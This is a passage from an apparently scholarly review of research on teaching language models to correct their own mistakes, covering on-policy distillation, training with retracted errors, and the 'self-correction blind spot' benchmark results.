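In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn a student model's own mistakes into corrective records. The student solves a problem one step at a time while a stronger teacher model calculates the probability of each step. A step fails if it falls below a limit, which is more lenient where the teacher rates several continuations as plausible. Because an error may have started earlier than it shows, the program then looks back for the point where the probability dropped most sharply. The teacher writes a correct continuation from the text before that point. The program joins the student's faulty attempt, a linking phrase and the teacher's correction into one text, and trains the student on it.

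The resulting text resembles the example of Ana crossing out 713, except that the model being trained made the mistake. Training on these texts improved average performance on reasoning tests by about 3%. Comparing them with otherwise identical texts built from a different model's mistakes would show how much of that gain comes from using the model's own.

### On-policy distillation

The nearest machine counterpart of contingent help is on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores text that the student model has just written. Data of this kind are called on-policy because they come from the learner's own behavior during training, while off-policy data record what someone else did. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, based the method explicitly on imitation learning with an expert who can be consulted. A typical version has four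 steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a problem.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates, at each position, how probable it finds the student's token given everything the student has written up to there.
3. The training procedure compares this with the probability that the student gave the same token.
4. It adjusts the student's weights, making a token more probable where the teacher's figure was higher and less probable where it was lower. The adjusted student then writes new answers.

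Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an AI company, uses this objective:

K = Σ [log p_student(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) − log p_teacher(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})],

averaged over the answers that the student writes. It is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The formula for pretraining looks similar, but there the text comes from the record. Here it comes from the student.

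Suppose the student begins its answer to 56 plus 27 with a 7, which it gave a 50% probability. If the teacher gives that 7 only 1%, the token adds log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9, to the total, and training makes it much less probable. If the student had begun with an 8, which it gave 40% and the teacher gave 98%, the token would add about −0.9 and become more probable.

Thinking Machines uses chess to explain the advantage of on-policy distillation, which it compares to having a coach grade every move a novice makes. Imitating recorded demonstrations is like watching a grandmaster play from positions the novice will rarely reach, and reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won.

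In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, the student models had between 77 million and 800 million parameters and the teacher model had about 3 billion. On-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual methods on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic problems. The students had already been through supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher can give useful feedback only on reasonably good text. Wood similarly picked children on the verge of understanding.

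Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from a stronger model's answers to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts raised this to 70%. The company estimated, by extending a trend line rather than completing a run, that reaching 70% with recorded answers alone would take about 2 million prompts and cost 9 to 30 times as much. In a separate experiment, a student trained on 5,120 of its own attempts at a single problem roughly matched its teacher on the whole AIME set. Grading many of the student's attempts evidently mattered more there than varying the problems.

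The developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, had already directly compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Distillation raised a model's score on the same test from 55.0% to 74.4% using 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning raised it from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 hours.

The method has since spread. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the open models MiMo and GLM-5 also used it in post-training. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) adds DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, but also names two recent models, MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash, whose developers relied on recorded answers instead.

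### When recorded demonstrations are enough

The theory turns out to be kinder to recorded demonstrations than the T² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed imitation under three conditions. The learner trains on the logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's choices, as language models do. It uses the same weights at every step, as language models also do. And it is capable of representing the expert's behavior exactly. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

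8R · log(2N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded runs, N is the number of possible strategies the learner is choosing between and R is the largest total reward. The length of the task matters only through R. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T and not to its square.

This is consistent with the earlier bound. A 1% error rate per step allows up to a 50% chance of departing from the expert somewhere in 50 steps, and so a loss of up to 25. Foster and colleagues instead use the chance of departing anywhere in the run. If that chance is 1%, the loss is at most 0.5. They proved that, under their conditions, the number of recorded runs needed to make this chance small doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. The older argument held the error rate per step fixed as tasks got longer, but a learner that trains on longer runs also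 gets more information from each one. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method of consulting the expert can reduce the dependence on task length any further.

Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Learners imitating a simulated walking figure or a player of the Atari game Beamrider did about as well on long tasks as on short ones. In the test closest to writing, however, a small language model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, and its shortfall grew with the length of the series. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, because a network needs to be more complex to handle longer series correctly.

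Tutoring transcripts only partly fit the conditions. A tutor who has an answer sheet or can see the pupil frown makes choices that can't be reproduced exactly from the text alone. Tutors also vary in how they respond to the same mistake. When experts vary, the number of recorded demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length, and consulting the expert doesn't solve this in general.

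A more basic limit is that the guarantee covers only how closely the learner matches the expert, however good or bad the expert is. In a tutoring transcript, the behavior to match is the tutor's and pupil's together, so the guarantee doesn't cover an answer given without a tutor.

Foster and colleagues also describe cases in which consulting the expert does help, and one of them resembles self-correction. In a two-step task, the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but a wrong first move is easy to correct at the second step. A learner with only the expert's records has to master that pattern. A learner that can ask the expert for advice may get the first step wrong and learn only how to correct it. The expert's records don't teach this correction, because the expert never needs it. Tutoring transcripts might, since they show pupils making mistakes and then recovering.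 They could give a model some of the benefit of consulting an expert without consulting one, provided the pupils' mistakes are similar to the model's own.

Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, compared the two kinds of training. They started with several specialist models trained from the same original model. Then they tried to combine the specialists' abilities in a fresh copy of the original, either by fine-tuning it on the specialists' successful answers or by on-policy distillation. They chose the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, separately for each method. In tests of four models with up to 8 billion parameters, neither method was consistently better at recovering the specialists' abilities. For the largest model, both recovered about 98% or 99% of the specialists' improvement, but on-policy distillation used 15 to 23 times as much processor time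 in training. This doesn't count the one-time work of generating the specialists' answers.

They also re-ran four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had done better. This time they tuned both methods and kept only correct or successful teacher answers for the fine-tuning.

| Task | Published lead of on-policy distillation | Lead in the new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming and following instructions | 5.5 points | 0.5 |
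| Grade-school word problems | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Household tasks in a text-based simulation | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| Mathematics with a Python tool | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Much of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation evidently came from comparing it with a poorly tuned alternative. Some of the gains described above may also shrink if the alternative is tuned better.

Xie and colleagues attribute the result partly to the student and teacher's common origin. If the student matches the teacher closely over whole answers, it rarely produces text unlike what it was trained on. They prove that the two models' success rates differ by at most √(L/2), where L is the divergence between them on the teacher's text, summed over the whole answer. If L is 0.02, the rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. In a thousand-token answer, though, that is an average divergence of only 0.00002 per token.

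The results changed when a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from larger teachers. On a group of interactive tasks, fine-tuning on recorded answers recovered 99.3% of the teachers' improvement, while on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. But the fine-tuned student lost an average of 14.8 points on tests of other abilities, while the student trained by on-policy distillation lost 3.3.

These findings undermine the claim that a learner must get feedback on its own attempts to perform well, much like the failed replication of the pyramid experiment. They are less encouraging for tutoring transcripts, because the records that worked so well were successful answers from models closely related to the student, and human lessons are very different. The tests also measured only results, not self-correction.

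### How the teacher differs from a tutor

A pupil can think about a tutor's question, but a student model never reads its teacher model's scores, which go only to the training procedure. In the version above, the teacher also scores only the tokens the student wrote. If the student never writes "that's too big", training can't reward the phrase, even if the teacher would have given it a high probability. Some versions avoid this by comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible token.

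The teacher may also fail to mark the mistake where a person would see it. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher penalized the words that started the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it. The penalty teaches the student to avoid that line of reasoning. It doesn't teach the student to reject the conclusion after following that reasoning, as Ana did when she crossed out 713.

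A human tutor has plenty of experience of pupils' mistakes, but a teacher model may be reading text that it would never write. Wang and colleagues, who built records from the student's mistakes, call this "reversed exposure bias". Their teachers' predictions drifted further from normal the longer they followed a student's text. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training can become unstable when the teacher and student differ greatly, because the teacher gives some of the student's tokens a probability near zero and the penalties become enormous. They reduced the influence of such tokens and had the teacher write the opening of some answers for the student to continue, a little like a tutor doing the first step of a sum.

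In *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let the teacher continue the student's answer from selected points instead of only judging the next token. The teacher became more certain as it wrote its own continuation, but not as it read more of the student's. Longer demonstrations weren't always better, because each extra token takes the text further from what the student would have written, so the method chooses the length separately at each point. This is closer to contingent help than a fixed demonstration is.

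The teacher's scores are sometimes wrong. It can give high probabilities to an incorrect answer written in a familiar style, and low ones to a correct answer that uses an unusual method. Gan and colleagues checked each answer independently and discarded it from training if the teacher's overall verdict disagreed with this check. This raised an 8-billion-parameter student's average on seven mathematics tests from 44.3% to 49.4%. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues also write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is unclear when the teacher's signal helps and when it does harm.

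On-policy distillation reproduces the withdrawal of help less well than the other parts of scaffolding. The student model writes its whole answer alone from the start of training, so it gets no help during the attempt that could later be withdrawn. The corrections shrink as the student becomes more like the teacher, but the teacher still checks every token.

DAgger has an option that looks more like fading, in which the expert takes over a share of the steps in the early rounds and this share can shrink from one round to the next. But the schedule is fixed in advance, while a contingent tutor would step in again after a failure. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert is in control only in the first round, often works best. With either method, the expert does the checking until training stops, so a learner can make fewer mistakes without learning to look for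 them.

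## Experiments on pretraining with mistakes and corrections

When Ana crosses out 713, the page shows a learner catching a mistake that nobody pointed out. Such text is rare, because people who notice a slip in their own writing usually delete it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a program to generate large amounts of it and pretrained models on it from scratch. They therefore knew exactly which mistakes and corrections were in each model's training data, which is much harder to establish for a model trained on web text.

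### Retracted steps in synthetic word problems

The problems look like school mathematics. One lists facts about film studios, dance studios and the bags in them, and asks how many backpacks a school called Central High has. The arithmetic is easy by design, because counting starts again from 0 after 22 (so 17 + 13 makes 7). The hard part is finding an order of steps in which each quantity depends only on quantities already worked out. Models typically go wrong by starting on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

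Some models read only perfect solutions. For the others, the program sometimes put a wrong step before the right one and retracted it at once, as in this line, where BACK stands for a special retraction marker:

> Define Film Studio's School Daypack as BACK.

The number of school daypacks depends on the number of messenger backpacks, which hasn't been calculated yet, so the next sentence calculates that first. The text doesn't explain what was wrong.

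The training problems took up to 15 operations to solve, and the hardest test problems took 23. All the models read the same number of tokens, so those that read retractions saw fewer problems. They still did much better:

| Chance of inserting a wrong step before each right one | Accuracy on 23-operation problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% |
| 5% | 83.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 90.6% |
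| 50% | 93.6% |

On harder problems, which took up to 21 operations in training and 32 in the test, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 93.9% at the highest rate.

Ye and colleagues tried leaving the wrong steps out of the training target, so that the models learned only the retractions and the right steps. They found this generally unnecessary, even though pretraining makes recorded mistakes more probable. The likely reason is that the mistakes were random. Suppose that two right steps and eight wrong ones are possible at some point, and that half of the recorded solutions start with a wrong one. Each right step then has a probability of 25% and each wrong step about 6%, so a model that writes the most probable step writes a right one. Pupils' mistakes are less evenly spread. If most pupils who get 47 plus 38 wrong write 715, a model will favor that answer when a mistake is likely, so training on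 real pupils' work may not be as harmless.

### Detection from error-free text

Ye and colleagues also examined models pretrained only on perfect solutions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell whether a quantity the model had just named was ready to be calculated. The probe was right 99% of the time and needed only a tiny adjustment to the model, so the ability to detect this kind of mistake came almost entirely from error-free pretraining.

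However, that average covers every quantity in a problem, including ones the model would never have chosen. When the model had just started on the wrong quantity, the probe detected the mistake only about 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model writes steps its internal state marks as wrong because it has to process all the candidate quantities at once before naming one. After naming a quantity, it can compute only that one, which makes a missing number easier to detect.

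They then used the probe to check each sentence as the model wrote it. If the probe detected a mistake, a program deleted the sentence and had the model try again, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from making another random attempt. But accuracy improved significantly when they replaced the probe with a perfect detector. The model could evidently do better on another try if its mistakes were reliably detected, so part of the problem was that the probe missed too many of them.

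### Fewer mistakes or more corrections?

An accuracy of 94% doesn't show how often a model corrected itself. Models trained on text with retractions at a rate of 20% retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, even on long problems. That could account for their gain of 14 points if about half of the retractions rescued a solution. But each retracted step in the training text also labels something that can't be calculated yet, and a model could learn from these examples to choose better steps in the first place. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes research that supports this possibility. Including reflection in the training text raised the accuracy of models' first attempts, while the reflection they wrote during tests mostly confirmed the answers they already had. Preventing Ye and colleagues' models from writing the retraction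 marker would show how much of their gain depended on using it.

Another of their experiments adds to the doubt. To find a method that would work on ordinary mathematics text, they made "fake" mistakes by copying a later step of a solution, inserting it early and retracting it. Some of these steps could already have been calculated at that point, so they weren't errors. At a rate of 20%, accuracy still reached 91.0%, almost the same as with genuine mistakes, but at 50% it fell to 61.1%. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require every retraction to follow an error. A model trained on such text could learn to retract right steps as well as wrong ones, as Carla does.

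The closest parallel to this work is in biology, and its results make the two explanations easier to tell apart. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, pretrained models to work out the order of amino acids in a peptide, or short protein, from mass spectrometer readings. They inserted wrong amino acids into the training sequences, each followed by a retraction marker and the right one. At the insertion rate that worked best, the share of peptides the model got entirely right rose from 52% to 60%, averaged over nine species.

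This model retracted without a cue in only 4.5% of sequences. About 68% of its retractions put back the same amino acid, and 13% fixed an error. Even if retraction had rescued every sequence in which it occurred, it would explain only slightly more than half of the eight-point gain. Its true contribution was probably below one point, and most of the gain came from making fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the constantly changing errors, which made it harder for the model to memorize its training sequences.

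### Adding corrections after pretraining

Adding this skill to a finished model would be cheaper for developers. Ye and colleagues tried to do so with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. Their starting model, trained only on perfect solutions, scored 78%. After LoRA with a retraction rate of 20%, it scored between 63% and 79%. Training all the weights raised the score to 88% but used as much text as the original pretraining.

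In a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) cites this result to argue that post-training is too late to teach error correction. The experiment shows only that the skill is hard to add to a model that has never seen a mistake, whereas a model trained on web text has seen many.

Zhang and colleagues got an even starker result with peptides, where a model that saw retractions only in fine-tuning never used the marker. But *Project Aletheia* (2026) found that fine-tuning can have some effect. After training on 496 logic-problem solutions that included recoverable errors, a small language model sometimes identified a contradiction and repaired it. A model trained on the same solutions with the errors removed never did. The repair rate was only 5%, and the experiment covered only one kind of problem.

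*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learning to correct artificial mistakes carries over to natural ones. The researchers fine-tuned three small post-trained models on multiplication problems and miniature Sudokus. A fifth of the training solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then gave each model an unfinished solution that ended in an error and checked whether it flagged the error. Some of these errors came from the program that inserted errors into the training solutions, and others came from a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions.

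Google's Gemma recognized 83% of the inserted multiplication errors but only 20% of the natural ones. On Sudoku, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. The inserting program could exactly reproduce 99% of the natural multiplication errors by Gemma's twin, so an unrealistic choice of errors doesn't explain the failure in multiplication. A model may respond differently to the same wrong number when it follows from the preceding work than when a program inserts it at random.

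This suggests that a model may not treat a forgotten carry as the same mistake wherever it occurs. Someone else's corrections may fail to help even when the errors match. But these models were fine-tuned only briefly, and reading many more corrections from the start of pretraining might teach a model to recognize mistakes more broadly.

### Base models given flawed reasoning

Ordinary pretraining text contains many kinds of mistakes and corrections, though nobody has arranged them to teach self-regulation. To see what models learn from this text, Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from OLMo-2, an open family of models. The checkpoints came from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The company tested each one on six sets of questions about mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge, for a total of 240 combinations of checkpoint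 and question set.

In one version of the test, checkpoints received flawed reasoning from another source, usually a stronger model told to introduce errors, followed by "Wait,". They recovered the right answer to at least one question in 231 of the 240 combinations. In the other version, they received their own flawed reasoning and did so in 154.

One success per set is a low standard, especially for the sets of other sources' errors, which contained between 605 and 9,070 items. The sets of the models' own errors contained between 41 and 988, so a checkpoint had fewer chances to succeed on them. The questions also differed in difficulty. The drop from 231 to 154 therefore doesn't measure the self-correction blind spot, which is a difference in how a model handles the same error when it is shown as someone else's and when it is shown as the model's own.

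The models' accuracy in correcting other sources' errors had an average correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining. For the models' own errors, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.69. The models also became more likely to say they had made a mistake as pretraining continued, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88. On most of the question sets, admitting a mistake was much more strongly correlated with the amount of pretraining than correcting it was.

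Essential AI's choice of questions probably exaggerates this difference. To compare checkpoints on identical questions, it kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had initially answered wrongly. For the largest model, that left 50 of the 1,209 questions in a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. These questions were unusually hard, and the rule excluded any question that further training had taught the model to answer. A model may well be better at correcting occasional slips than mistakes on problems it has never been able to solve.

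### How much the cue contributes

Essential AI also varied the cue. After flawed reasoning from another source, it added nothing, "Wait," or "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy rose with pretraining even when it added nothing, was higher with "Wait," and was highest when the text admitted the mistake. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* fits the middle result with a simple formula:

A_wait = e · A_told + (1 − e) · A_none,

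where e is the share of answers in which the model explicitly mentions a mistake after "Wait,". A_told is its accuracy after the full admission, and A_none is the share it gets right with no cue and without mentioning a mistake. If e were 40%, A_told 60% and A_none 20%, the formula would give 36%. On this account, "Wait," works when the model takes it to mean that something is wrong, and otherwise makes no difference. More pretraining made the models more likely to take it that way.

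Telling a model that its answer is wrong also gives it information. On a true-or-false question, that is enough to identify the right answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested small models by telling them only that their previous answer was incorrect and asking for another. The gains were small and inconsistent, and came partly from models simply switching answers. This is less of a problem with GSM8K, where the answer could be any number, than with the multiple-choice questions in some of Essential AI's other material.

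Essential AI also measured how strongly models tend to continue from a mistake without a cue. It took flawed reasoning and appended either the right answer or the wrong answer that matched it. The models assigned the wrong answer a higher probability. The difference shrank over pretraining and almost disappeared in some checkpoints of the largest model, so a large base model may stop favoring the wrong answer without yet favoring the right one.

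### Reflection without a cue

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, asked how often a base model reconsiders its work without prompting. They gave 500 mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-1.5B and searched its answers for words such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". About 0.6% of the answers, or three in 500, contained such words.

A word count can't show whether the model found a mistake. In Zhu and colleagues' published example, the model has to find the first term of a sequence whose thirteenth term is 2016. At its eighth step it writes that it will "reconsider" how the terms are related, but it eventually answers 2 instead of the correct 504. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) notes more generally that models don't reliably correct errors even when they reflect.

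Zhu and colleagues then took solutions by a related reasoning model, cut them off just before the word "wait", and gave them to the base model to continue. The base model now wrote a reflection in 18.6% of cases. They interpret this as a hidden capacity that the reasoning model's text brings out. But that text is also a cue, because reasoning models write "wait" constantly, often when nothing is wrong. In one published solution, the reasoning model finds the right coordinates of a point and then writes "wait" twice more while rechecking them. The base model may have picked up the word as Dev picked up "let me check".

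Evidence from the model's internal states has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's state just before a reflection with its state at similar punctuation marks that no reflection followed. The two groups formed separate clusters, even in the base model. This shows that the model represents whether it is about to reflect, but not that it represents whether it has made a mistake. Ye and colleagues' probe tested for mistakes directly, so it is better evidence that a model detects them.

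A further experiment also supports the idea of an unused capacity. The researchers calculated the average difference between the two groups of states and used it to steer the base model towards reflection as it wrote. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 44.8% to 56.8%, while appending "wait" raised it only to 46.0%. Since steering involved no further training, the base model must already have been capable of the better answers. Steering also doubled the length of the answers and slightly lowered accuracy on a set of science questions. The extra working may have helped as much as correction did, and the researchers had to decide how strongly to steer the model.

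### Three abilities that come apart

In these experiments, the abilities to detect a mistake, correct it after a cue and correct it without one don't appear together. The models that Ye and colleagues trained on error-free data encoded information about their mistakes but seldom used it. The OLMo-2 checkpoints could repair some flawed reasoning after "Wait,", and Qwen2.5 almost never paused without a cue. Because the models and tasks differed, the comparison would be weak without cases in which a single model has one ability but lacks another.

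Wu and colleagues found such a case. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of the natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct the error, it repeated the same wrong step, sometimes right after writing that it had made a mistake. The researchers suggest that a model may learn separate processes for calculating a step and checking it, without learning to use the check to change the calculation. In Nelson and Narens's terms, such a model would have monitoring but lack control.

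A simpler explanation is that finding the right answer is harder than noticing a wrong one. Someone who can't do long division may still see that a result is too big. A model that did connect checking to calculation could therefore show the same pattern because its arithmetic is weak. Weak arithmetic explains less when models fail to correct mistakes on problems they can solve with a cue, because the cue doesn't teach them any mathematics. In those cases, the model lacks whatever would make it stop and check its work.

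### From retraction markers to tutors

A retraction marker provides none of a tutor's questions, hints or extra help after a failure. Ye and colleagues' program also had every right answer and retracted each wrong step immediately, while Ana's tutor had to help her find the mistake over several turns. The researchers' training text is more like Ana's second sum, which she corrects alone, than her first.

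That makes it a better example for self-regulation in one respect. The correction appears in the solver's own writing, so a model doesn't have to transfer it from a tutor's lines to its own. The experiment shows that reading many self-corrections can improve a model's work, and Zhang and colleagues' version shows that it can produce a little correction without a cue. Neither shows that a model could benefit as much from reading someone else's corrections. To find out, researchers could train two models on the same synthetic problems and mistakes, one with the solver's retractions and the other with a tutor's questions, and then have both solve new problems alone.

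### Reasoning written by other models

One advantage of the synthetic experiments over those with OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 is that their training text can't contain anything unexpected. A base model trained on web text may have learned to write "Wait, let me check" from chatbot answers posted online, or from reasoning that its developers added to its training data. The habit might then come from another model's post-training, as with the dialogues that Llama wrote for Akter and colleagues.

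Model-written text is already part of ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu used Nemotron-CC, a web collection that language models have partly rewritten. In Nvidia's comparisons, models trained on it scored three points higher on standard tests than models trained on DCLM, and seven points higher than models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Both of those collections are filtered but not rewritten, so developers have a good reason to prefer rewritten text.

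OLMo-2 is probably less affected than most models. Its developers pretrained it in stages, and Essential AI used only checkpoints from the first stage, so material added later can't explain the results. Essential AI calls the training text "organic web datasets" and cites DCLM, which Allen-Zhu describes as heavily filtered but not rephrased. Filtering for quality wouldn't necessarily remove chatbot answers that people had posted, but the first stage probably contained little text that developers had generated to teach reasoning. But the web also contains many forum arguments, corrected homework and debugging notes, so the OLMo-2 results can't be attributed to tutoring in particular.

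Contamination is harder to rule out in Zhu and colleagues' experiment because Alibaba hasn't released Qwen2.5's training text. The few reflections the base model wrote without a cue, and the many more it wrote after another model's reasoning, could both come from synthetic solutions in its pretraining data. Repeating the test on OLMo-2's first-stage checkpoints would largely avoid this problem, and because their training text is public, researchers could also search it for the phrases they were counting.

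## Correcting others' errors versus one's own

In a tutoring transcript, the pupil writes a wrong answer, such as 715, and the tutor objects. A model that predicts the transcript well therefore learns to find mistakes in someone else's lines, whereas self-regulation requires finding them in its own. Essential AI's base models recovered from other sources' flawed reasoning more often than from their own, but the two sets contained different mistakes. A fair comparison would use the same mistake in both cases and change only whether it appears to be the model's own or someone else's.

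### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made this comparison with 14 open non-reasoning models that had been post-trained. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers separating the user's turns from the model's. Tsui put the same mistake in either the user's turn or the model's. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks, and the model has to continue a reply that already begins "The answer is 3." In a published example, the model corrected the user at some length in the first version, but ended its turn without adding anything in the second.

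The test had three sets of questions. One consisted of 286 very easy questions like this one. For another, GPT-4.1 inserted errors into the solutions of 1,313 grade-school word problems. The last contained 448 harder mathematics problems with genuine mistakes by language models. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

B = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | error in the user's message).

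A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, solved 97.4% of the word problems when the error was the user's and 65.5% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot on that set was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 32.8%.

The 14 open models did much worse, with an average blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

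| Where the error appeared | Very easy questions | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

The models could solve most of these problems, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they left so many errors uncorrected. Skill at correcting others' errors evidently doesn't carry over by itself to correcting one's own.

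The blind spot is a ratio, so it can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89% on the harder mathematics, but it fixed only 18% of users' errors and 2% of its own. Claude Sonnet 4 had a much smaller blind spot on the word problems, but its gap was twice as wide in percentage points.

The two versions also differ in where the error comes in the conversation. When a user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, a chat model can ignore the wrong answer and solve the problem from the beginning. When the error is in its own reply, it has to interrupt a solution that is already under way. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference between starting afresh and continuing, rather than from whose mistake it is. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the error's position from whose turn it is in, and so limits the conclusions to "conversational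 role".

As in Essential AI's test, every item contained an error. The 89.3% therefore shows that models can often recover after this cue, but it doesn't show that they would leave right answers alone.

### Natural mistakes and reasoning models

Tsui had inserted the errors in the models' replies, which allowed the same error to appear in a user's message too. To test how far the result applies to real mistakes, Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and failed to correct, and showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% of cases (about six of 138) to 10.8% (14 of 130), depending on the model and the collection of errors.

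The collections contained only errors that the models had left uncorrected, so the success rate in their own replies was zero by construction, and these percentages don't measure blind spots. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the share of natural errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. Some of the recoveries may have been luck, though, because a second attempt at a question sometimes succeeds without the model detecting any error.

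This contrasts with the main experiment. Models fixed 88% of the inserted errors in word problems when a user appeared to have made them, but changing the apparent author didn't help them fix roughly nine in ten of their natural mistakes. This is probably because the models could have solved the problems with inserted errors, but often can't solve the ones where they make mistakes naturally. Consistent with this, the share of recoveries rose to between 10.5% and 12.5% when Tsui left out the hardest competition problems from one collection. The blind spot is real, but weak mathematics is probably a bigger obstacle to small models correcting their own work.

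In reasoning models, the gap was small and sometimes reversed. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fixed 91.6% of the errors inserted in its own word problems and 88.9% of those in the users'. But an 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 49% on the very easy questions, so such training doesn't always remove it.

The Qwen3 models provide the clearest comparison because users can switch their reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own replies. With reasoning on, the same weights recovered from 84.3%, and adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate to 86.8%. The model can therefore correct its own errors in both modes, but with reasoning off it rarely does so without a cue.

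### Training text without self-correction

Tsui attributes the blind spot to supervised fine-tuning examples, which rarely show anyone correcting themselves. To test this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in collections of these examples. In five ordinary collections, the typical answer contained none of these words, and 95% of answers contained at most one. The typical answer contained 30 of them in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. People who write example answers for a chatbot tidy them up first, so the chatbot learns what a finished answer looks like but not how the writer reached it.

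A training experiment gives stronger evidence than the word count, which is a crude measure. Tsui used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the collections written by reasoning models. The blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the very easy questions, the model recovered from 61.9% of the errors in its own replies, up from 13.6%.

That percentage slightly overstates the improvement. The model's rate of correcting users' errors fell from 79.7% to 67.8% on the same questions, which makes the calculated blind spot smaller. If that rate had not fallen, the blind spot would have dropped from 83% to 22%, instead of the reported 9%. The improvement is still large, and it is encouraging for the idea that reading can teach self-correction. The examples recorded another model's reasoning, and more than 98% of them came from outside mathematics, yet training on them improved the model's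 correction of its own mathematical errors.

LoRA had done little for the model that Ye and colleagues pretrained only on perfect solutions. Llama was pretrained on web text, so a few thousand examples may have been enough to bring out a habit it had already partly learned. But those examples showed a solver catching its own mistakes, as Ana does in her second sum. In a tutoring transcript, the correction follows a change of speaker, so training on many transcripts could teach a model exactly the pattern in Tsui's table.

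The models' internal states also support the idea that the speaker matters. For two small models, Tsui recorded the internal state at the last token of each error and calculated the average difference between the states for errors in the model's reply and those for errors in the user's message. A difference calculated on word problems also applied to the other sets, so it depended little on the particular question. Tsui then subtracted this difference while a model was processing an error in its own reply, to make the state more like that for a user's error. Qwen2.5-7B's success on the word problems rose from 19.0% to 60.8%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 1.9% to 31.4%, about half its rate for users' errors.

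At the strongest setting, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens the model's turn before making the correction, as if its own reply had become a message from someone else. It had apparently learned to correct mistakes in the tutor's role, and the change had put it in that role. "Wait" seems to work differently, since it barely moved the models' states in this direction but improved their corrections at least as much.

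### Reading one's own words as evidence

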